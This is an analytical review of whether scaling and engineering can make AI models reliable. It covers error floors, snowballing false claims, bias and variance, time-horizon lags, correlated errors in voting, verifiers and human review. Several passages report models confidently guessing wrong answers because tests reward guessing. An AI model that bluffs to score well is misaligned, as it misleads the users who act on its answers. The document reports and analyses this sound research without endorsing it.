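The published scaling laws describe prediction loss, which doesn't directly give a task's error rate. Loss averages over every word, including many that don't affect whether an answer is right, so a model that only got better at predicting commas would have a lower loss but make the same mistakes. A small improvement in success per step can also prevent many failures on long tasks. As the basic calculation for long tasks showed, raising success per step from 99% to 99.9% raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

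The calculation would also change if error rates had a floor. Loss has one because people write unpredictably. After "I had lunch with", no model can reliably predict which name comes next. But this doesn't imply a floor for error rates, since a task can have one right answer even if there are many ways to word it.

If a task has an error floor, early results may not reveal it. Suppose two systems both start with a 10% error rate and improve with a scaling exponent (a) of 0.5. The first improves towards zero and the second towards a floor of 1%. To reach 5%, the first needs 4 times its starting computing power and the second about 5 times, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. To reach 1.1%, the first needs about 83 times and the second 8,100 times. A developer could therefore spend a lot before finding out which system it has.

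Better methods also lower the error rate at any given level of computing power. An algorithm that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computing power reduces errors as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would. That reduction is about two-thirds if the exponent a is 0.5 and about a fifth if a is 0.1.

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of accurate predictions of text, and it works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says it has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is less suited to work such as picking a research topic, because nobody can judge the choice quickly or precisely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that other work may not have sped up. The amount of scaling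 needed for each extra nine of reliability is therefore unlikely to be the same for every kind of task, and measured failures are a better guide than the formula.

### Larger models that stopped declining

In a well-known 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had declined to answer.

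A larger model can give more wrong answers than a smaller one even while its accuracy improves. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, while a larger one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. The larger model is better for someone who needs an answer to every question, but someone who acts on every answer the model gives would make 35 mistakes instead of 20.

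Zhou and colleagues' finding is now mainly of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models guess because tests reward it, which has little to do with model size, and developers have since trained strong models to decline questions instead. In the Artificial Analysis results from October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The finding is good evidence that scaling alone doesn't make a model cautious. It doesn't show that error rates have a floor or that lowering them gets steadily harder, because developers can change how often a model guesses without changing its size.

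### Long answers that get worse as they go

A model that gives a false birthplace in its second sentence has to continue from that sentence, and may go on to invent a school in the same town. Researchers call this snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether snowballing gets better or worse as models grow.

The study used 11 open-weight models from three families, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers from memory about people and other subjects. Claude split each answer into separate claims and checked them, usually by searching the web. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve relating the chance that a claim was false to its position in the answer.

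As models grew, the share of false claims at the start of an answer fell by a factor of up to 7, but the relative rise in false claims between the start and the end, which Chakrabarti calls degradation, grew by a factor of up to 39. Both figures come from Qwen3 models writing biographies. The first compares the 32-billion-parameter model with the 0.6-billion one. The second compares it with the 1.7-billion one, because the smallest model's degradation was not clearly above zero.

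The figure of 39 greatly overstates the problem. The share of false claims rose from 90% to about 95% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a relative increase of 6%, and from 14% to about 45% in the 32-billion-parameter model, an increase of 230%. The small model had almost no room to get worse, and the large model's rate was still less than half as high at the end of its answers.

A broader set of 401 prompts gives a clearer picture. The figures for the end of the answer follow from Chakrabarti's other two:

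| Qwen3 model (parameters) | False claims at the start | Relative rise | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Larger models were more accurate at both the start and the end of an answer, but they improved much less at the end. A fairer measure of the decline is the odds of a false claim, meaning the number of false claims for each true one, because odds have no upper limit. On these prompts, the odds rose about 1.5-fold over an answer in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1-fold in the largest. The odds also rose more steeply in the largest models of the other two families than in the smallest. On the biographies, and on a third set of topics from real chat logs, the effect of size differed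 between families. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the decline gets moderately worse with size on one set of prompts, by far less than 39-fold.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to add a nine of reliability, which means cutting errors tenfold. If false claims follow a power law in the number of parameters, the smallest and largest models imply an exponent of about 0.44 at the start of an answer and 0.24 at the end. A further tenfold cut would then take a model about 200 times larger for the opening claims and about 17,000 times larger for the closing ones. Two data points can't establish a power law, and better training could change both estimates. Still, the study suggests that scaling improves reliability much more slowly in long answers than in short ones. It gives no sign of a floor, because the error rate at the end of these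 answers fell with every increase in size.

Chakrabarti also looked at pairs of neighbouring claims, using only answers that contained both true and false ones. In the smallest model, a claim was false 74% of the time after a true claim and 80% of the time after a false one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both rates were lower, at 29% and 50%, but false claims were more clustered. The clustering could mean that one false claim causes the next, or that both come from a part of the subject where the model is often wrong.

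To separate these explanations, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside each of six smaller ones and used it to adjust the smaller model's word choices when the two diverged. This removed between 35% and 74% of later false claims. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, which was meant to rule out a simple transfer of knowledge. But it still used the larger model's probabilities at every adjusted word, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what such a correction could achieve, because it requires running a better model alongside.

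The models answered without working through a problem first, and none was close in size to the leading commercial systems. No person checked Claude's verdicts. The study also left out code, dialogue and answers based on supplied documents, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can look things up and test its work.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model can give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues, whose work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, separated these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

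error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is A and a model picks B in all 30 attempts, its error is all bias, but if its choices vary among A, B, C and D, much of its error is variance. The team calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

It collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tests included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, and tasks that required repairing real software. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

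To study the effect of model size, the team gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters general-knowledge questions sorted by difficulty. Larger models made smaller errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Variance's share of the error shrank with size on easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or grew because variance fell more slowly than bias, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They found a similar pattern in transformers they trained to imitate each step of a program that minimizes a mathematical function.

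Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the amount of variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 12, with 6 from each. Variance's share has doubled from 25% to 50%, but its amount has fallen by 40%. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, drew this distinction in reply to a critic, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce overall error but not to change how it divides between bias and variance.

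Critics have objected to both the term and the experiment. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the researchers switch between it and the word's everyday meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the extra scatter in longer attempts would come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

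This objection applies less to the results on model size, which are also more relevant to reliability. They suggest that on the hardest tasks a model can attempt, scaling improves accuracy more than consistency. This fits the Princeton team's finding that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Because variance was still falling, the results point to higher costs or a longer delay in reaching reliability rather than a fixed limit on it.

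Variance is also the kind of error that extra computing can reduce after training. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 it tried, and bias did not change. An agent can't use this kind of averaging for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### How far does the 99% horizon trail?

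The best evidence for the optimists comes from time horizons. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On this account, developers were already making agents more reliable as they made them more capable.

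If two horizons grow at the same pace, the shorter one follows the longer one after a fixed delay:

lag = D × log₂ r

D is the doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues put at about 3.6 months, and r is how many times shorter the second horizon is. At r = 4, the second horizon is two doublings behind, or about 7 months. At r = 10, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or 12 months. Most of METR's 80% horizons fall in that range.

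An agent's horizon gets shorter as the required success rate rises, and how much shorter depends on k, which describes how the agent's hazard rate changes during a task. The 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon if k is 1, and about 1,160 times shorter if k is 0.6.

| Success rate | Lag behind the 50% horizon if k = 1 | Lag if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
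| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

The best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend and the curve both hold, agents will complete 99% of tasks of that length by about September 2028 if k is 1, or December 2029 if k is 0.6. Each further nine would take another 12 months if k is 1, or 20 months if k is 0.6. Ord estimated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about four years. These projections are the most hopeful version of the delay reading of "hard barrier", in which high reliability arrives a few years late and error rates have no floor.

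The calculation assumes that the gap between the horizons stays the same as models improve. Ord's finding that k had hardly changed between older and newer models supports this. The 50% and 80% horizons have also grown at similar rates, but this is weaker evidence because both come from one fitted curve.

### What could change the lag

A slower trend would lengthen the lag in proportion. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its tasks in January 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. While that share is small, a developer can multiply spending on reinforcement learning by moving money from other uses, but later that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

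A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about three and a half years with k = 1, or six years with k = 0.6. METR notes that growth that later levels off can look exponential in its early stages, so the smooth trend so far doesn't rule out a slowdown.

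The measurement of this pace has weaknesses too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis otherwise supported the doubling time, could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times indicate, and horizons would be growing faster than its figures suggest.

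The lag could also be shorter, because doubling task length does not always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. If k is 0.6, the best models' 99% horizon was about 84 seconds in November 2026, just below that range. Once the horizon reached 2 minutes, it could move to about 30 minutes with little improvement in the models. In the lag calculation, that step takes 14 months.

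Naam, however, argues that the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's data implied, widening the gap between actual and projected horizons. The comparison covers only four months at one company, but an error in the growth rate would matter more here than an error in the horizons. If horizons in everyday work doubled once a year, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length about six years after the 50% horizon with k = 1, and about ten years after it with k = 0.6. Employers would also have to wait longer for the 50% horizon to reach the length of their tasks.

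## Can unreliable models be built into reliable systems?

Employers may not have to wait for models to become reliable if engineers can catch or cancel out the models' errors. Engineers already do this with other unreliable parts. In computer memory, for example, error-correcting codes repair bits that flip by accident. The case for a hard barrier holds only if nothing outside a deep learning model can do the same for its mistakes. Engineers have four main ways to try: taking a vote among several attempts, splitting a task into small steps, checking the output with a verifier, and passing doubtful cases to people.

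### Taking a vote

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt. The majority of three attempts is right if all three succeed (72.9%) or exactly two do (24.3%), for a total of 97.2%. With five attempts, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, to argue that five votes cut a 5% error rate to about 0.1%. They state that the calculation assumes independent errors.

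A model that fails the same tasks every time breaks that assumption. Suppose it always fails the same 5% of tasks and solves each of the others 94.7% of the time, so that its average is still 90%. Three votes now give 94.2% and five give 94.9%, but no number of votes can pass 95%. METR's repeated runs suggest this is a realistic worry, since GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its limit.

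Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote of three answers is right only 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time.

### Programs that fail together

An obvious remedy is to take a vote among systems built by different people. Software engineers tried this long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output.

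Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

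Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight failed at once. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For instance, a program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

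Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, against an expected 115.

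Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for three would have been below one. Ron and colleagues' counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed the same 419 tests, so any trio that included at least two of those programs also failed those tests. The usual cause was another geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent or the programming language often didn't remove the error. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had already concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

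### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes voting less effective at correcting mistakes, because buyers would naturally choose the most accurate models to vote.

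Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

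That last kind of figure sets a ceiling. If every model is wrong on a question, no vote among them and no method of choosing between them can produce the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with pools of up to 67 models:

| Task | Questions every model got wrong | Ceiling for any vote or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5.2% | 94.8% |
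| Hard programming problems | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | about 0% | about 100% |

The counts behind these percentages are small, with only five programming problems that no model solved. Some of the unanimous errors may also be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and traced some of the agreement on answers marked wrong to flawed questions. The multiple-choice result is less encouraging than it looks, because with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck, and nobody can tell which one.

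Few systems get near the ceiling. When Chen took majority votes among three models, the votes did worse on average than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Combining different models of similar quality worked better, beating repeated answers from the single best model by about three percentage points. That gain helps where mistakes are serious, but it is far short of the tenfold cut in errors needed to add another nine of reliability.

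### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better on small steps than on whole tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Tower of Hanoi, the stacking puzzle from the Tufts robot study. A larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one, and with 20 disks the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes, and one is enough to fail the puzzle.

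Their system, MAKER, asks for one move per call. The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive the rest of the history, so a long record of moves can't confuse it. The system repeats each request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then starts the next step from that answer. It also discards replies that are very long or in the wrong format, because the team had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

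If the right answer has probability p on each try and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, a step is wrong about once in a billion times, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly about 99.9% of the time. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on long stretches of moves would not have worked. At 99.9% per move, a run of 10,000 moves is entirely correct less than once in 20,000 attempts, so correct runs would not form a majority.

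MAKER solved the puzzle without error, but it came closer to failing than the formula suggests. One step took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. If the model had favored a wrong move on even one of the million steps, voting would have selected it.

Critics doubt that such puzzles show much about other work. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who objected to an earlier Apple study that used the same puzzle, arguing that the puzzle tests "computer-like algorithm-following" more than reasoning. O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* points out that someone who knows the method wouldn't think of listing thousands of moves by hand. A short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly.

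Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose a puzzle with a known solution to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also limits what the result shows. The prompt contained the strategy, a few lines described everything relevant about the position, and every step had one right answer that the model nearly always found. Someone who splits up a legal dispute or a research project has none of these advantages, and a step can be wrong however many models vote for it. The team accepts that open-ended steps may carry uncertainty that voting can't remove. It reports promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models choose the subtasks themselves, but multiplication also has a known method. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long puzzles, again supplied the best strategy in the prompt.

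The method therefore suits long routine procedures, such as converting a million records to a new format. An employer might still do better to have the model write a program to convert them and check the program.

### When a program can check the answer

With a verifier that makes no mistakes, a model needs only one correct attempt. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 114 independent attempts. Each further nine of reliability (to 99%, then 99.9%) takes another 114 attempts, whereas if error falls as a power law with training, each further nine multiplies the computing power needed. Repeated attempts help only on problems that the model has some chance of solving.

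Mathematics has the best verifiers. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. When Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, the number of failed attempts along the way did not affect the result, because the checker would have rejected them. A model that is wrong 98% of the time can therefore help to produce mathematics that is more trustworthy than most human proofs. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement means what it should, which usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

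Most verifiers are less sound than this, and a weak one is of little use to a weak model. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also lets through 1% of wrong ones:

| Model's success rate | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 2% | 33% |

When a model is nearly always wrong, the verifier checks so many wrong answers that those it accepts by mistake make up a third of all accepted answers. Reducing that share to about 0.5% would require a verifier that accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000.

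Software tests are verifiers of this imperfect kind. In the missile experiment, a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200 acceptance tests. Of the 48 agent-written programs that passed, 21 later failed at least one of the million tests. More acceptance tests would have caught these faults, but only because the researchers had a reference program that supplied the right output for every test. A team writing new software usually has to work out the expected results itself.

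Much other work has no such check. Whether a company should enter a new market, or whether a research topic is worth three years, may become clear only after the money or time is spent. Developers often ask a second model to judge the first one's work, but this brings back the problem of mistakes that both models share. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory. Its guarantees apply to networks of agents that can soundly check each other's individual claims, and do not cover debate between models, whose arguments can be persuasive and wrong.

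### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system can also become more reliable by attempting less. In the 1980s, two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew switched to other procedures. Swedish railways used the same approach for signals in the Gothenburg area, where a disagreement turned the lights red. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because both could stop safely.

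Accepting only the answers on which several language models agree can reduce errors, but somebody else then has to handle the remaining cases. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, against 72.0% of all items. A company that accepted only unanimous verdicts would cut the error rate on the cases it automated from 28% to 9%, but would have to pay people to decide the other 681. Even if those people made no mistakes, 29 of the 1,000 verdicts would still be wrong.

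People can catch more errors in the same review time when a model's confidence scores better identify its likely mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an insurer processes 10,000 claims a month with a model that is right 95% of the time. The model ranks the claims by confidence, and the insurer sends the least confident ones to staff, who spend five minutes on each and catch 95% of the errors they see. The least confident fifth of the claims contains 400 of the model's 500 errors, and the least confident half contains 480.

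| Share sent to staff | Errors in the rest | Errors staff miss | Overall success | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 98.8% | 167 |
| 50% | 20 | 24 | 99.6% | 417 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 99.75% | 833 |

The first 167 hours of review remove 380 errors. The next 250 hours remove 76, and the last 416 remove only 19. The insurer can't reach 99.9%, because its reviewers make mistakes too. They may also become less careful as errors get rarer, which would lower the figures in the bottom rows further.

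All of this depends on the ranking. If the model's confidence were unrelated to which claims were wrong, sending a fifth of them to staff would leave 405 errors instead of 120. The Princeton study gives some cause for concern, since the most accurate agent on GAIA ranked its own answers only slightly better than chance. Chen tested the effect with a cheap model that was right 74.8% of the time and a strong one that was right 92.1% of the time. The cheap model answered each question several times, and the system passed the question to the strong model if the answers disagreed. This did 12 percentage points better than passing on the same number of questions at random. When Chen added noise to the signal until it was hardly better than chance, the advantage shrank to one point.

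Disagreement between two different models is another possible signal, though shared errors weaken it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. The weaker model then exposes 90% of the better one's mistakes by disagreeing. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers, both accept 2.1%, and the weaker model exposes only 57%. In the worst case it exposes none. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. These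 were open-weight models, some of them small, so leading systems may make fewer shared errors, though Kim's results suggest that the ones they do make will be more alike.

### Which work escapes the barrier?

An external verifier can make up for a model's errors if it is sound and easy to run. Such verifiers are available in formal mathematics, in searches for a solution that is hard to find but easy to test, and for programs with a complete specification and a trustworthy way to check them. In these cases, a better model mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

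Engineers can partly overcome a model's unreliability when the work is routine and high-volume. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that no finite set of fixes can make a model reliable at everything, but that a system with a fixed job, such as reviewing one kind of contract, fails in a small number of recurring ways. Engineers can then remove whole classes of error, for example by having a program do the arithmetic or by allowing only output in a valid format. This is plausible, and it resembles how Waymo works, with a limited service area, repeated repairs and remote staff for doubtful situations. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a finding that two types of error cover 86% of failures on a set of programming problems, but one of those types, a failed assertion, usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer,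 which hundreds of different mistakes can cause. A system with a fixed job can probably fail roughly 10 to 100 times less often than the model alone, at a cost that depends on how many cases still need a person.

The remedies help least with open-ended work that takes at least as much effort to check as to redo. Verifying a long market analysis requires reading the sources and repeating much of the reasoning, and a panel of models may all miss the same errors. The remedies also help little when a decision is urgent and there is no safe way to stop, since a person can't review it in time. In both cases, the user has to rely mostly on the model's own error rate, so how soon the model can be trusted depends on how quickly training lowers that rate.

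## What do surveys, panels and forecasts of experts say?

How far and how soon training will lower error rates is partly a question about the future, so researchers have also asked experts for their judgement. Few of these interviews, surveys and forecasts addressed reliability directly. Most were about whether deep learning will lead to machines as able as people, which someone can doubt for reasons unrelated to error rates.

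### Forty limitations from 25 interviews

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 people about the limits of deep learning, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest in psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer asked what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning software that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. The study, published in 2021, lists 40 limitations that the interviewees named.

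In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone reworded the 34 entries of an earlier list as abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. Four of these clearly concern reliability. The first, uncertainty estimation, is part of what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. Two others concern robustness: cross-domain generalisation, which means applying what a system learned in one area to another, and coping with "brittle environments", which are irregular and give little quick feedback. The fourth, metric identification, means choosing a measure of success that a system can maximise only by doing the task as intended, and not by learning a shortcut.

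Cremer's final list also includes adversarial attacks. None of the 34 earlier entries is about consistency, perhaps because many networks of the time, such as image classifiers, normally gave the same output for the same input.

The study can't show whether reliability is the central obstacle. Cremer chose interviewees for the variety of their views and didn't rank the limitations or count how many people supported each one, so a problem one person mentioned in passing looks the same on the list as one most of them thought decisive. Cremer also did all the interviewing and coding alone, and most of the interviewees were in London, Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area.

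The interviews predate GPT-3, and many of the 34 entries are out of date. Current models can do several of the things listed, including grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about images and searching for mathematical proofs. The entry on uncertainty estimation has held up better. In the Princeton study, the most accurate agent on GAIA was barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This fits the view that reliability is harder to achieve than new skills, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because one convincing demonstration is enough to take a skill off the list, while nobody has said how good uncertainty estimation must be to count as achieved.

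Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped which abilities might depend on others. They suggested that flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, would help a system learn continually and act when rewards come long after the actions that earned them. They presented the map as a first attempt, but later evidence supports this part of it. Models did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they could keep their earlier reasoning.

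### Who was right about generalisation?

Cremer identified five questions that optimists and pessimists both raised to support opposite conclusions:

- Do networks form abstract concepts?
- Do they generalise well enough?
- Can they build causal models that explain what they observe?
- Will planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Do they need to learn by intervening in the real world?

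Generalisation is the issue most relevant to reliability. The optimists were impressed that trained networks handled fresh test data well and could find useful features without human guidance. They expected more data and computing power to bring new skills, including reasoning and planning, and thought trial and error could produce them without much theory. The pessimists thought that generalisation, language and reasoning all required missing insights. They also argued that scaling up deep learning would be too inefficient, because each new feature needed a disproportionate amount of new data. One said, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere", because it worked well only on fairly well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data.

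The optimists have since turned out to be right about skills. Language models can reason well enough to prove open conjectures and can learn unfamiliar games. This progress came only partly from scale, because developers also added reinforcement learning and gave models time to work through a problem. Miller and colleagues' results on shifted images also favour the optimists.

The pessimists were mostly wrong about what deep learning could learn to do, but their point about data has held up better. Covering rare cases can still take huge amounts of data, and KataGo's defences worked poorly against new kinds of attack. The remark about well-defined tasks was too strong, though models still learn most easily where a program can check the answer.

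### The AAAI panel and its survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a leading scientific society, set up a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. It also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

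In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not just the language models mentioned in the headline.

This result is weak evidence about reliability, because respondents could have answered "unlikely" for many other reasons, such as models' inability to learn on the job. Their answers also depended on what they counted as a current approach. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models was just taking off while the panel was working, and some respondents may have seen it as more scaling and others as a new method.

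The survey's questions about factuality and trustworthiness bear more directly on reliability. AAAI calls a system factual if it refrains from making false statements. A trustworthy system must also be understandable to people, be robust, and respect human values. About 60% of respondents disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. At the time, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

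That prediction has held so far, since Artificial Analysis found that some leading models still often guess when they lack the answer. But Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed in the same test, so a developer can make guessing far rarer without meeting the high standard of having "solved" factuality.

The remedies respondents favoured suggest that many did not object to deep learning itself. New neural network designs were the most popular option; 73% rated them important or very important for factuality, and 77% for trustworthiness. A new kind of neural network trained on data would still be deep learning. But 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this estimate because language models found the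 proofs, though nobody has said how to measure the share of techniques that are symbolic.

Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The percentages AAAI gives for agents are consistent with 167 people answering. More than 75% said that factuality and trustworthiness were relevant to their own research. These respondents know the subject well, but working on it may also incline them to think that it needs much more work.

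The panel was less pessimistic in places. Its chapter on embodied systems says there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far to agents with human-level performance. The chapter on reasoning calls for more research to guarantee that models reason correctly, especially when they act on their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also describes the performance of current systems as uneven and unreliable. That judgement applies to systems at the time, and it is compatible with an error floor, a cost limit or a delay.

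### What developers of agents report

The most direct evidence comes from people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Reliability, defined as consistent correct behaviour over time, was the top development challenge.

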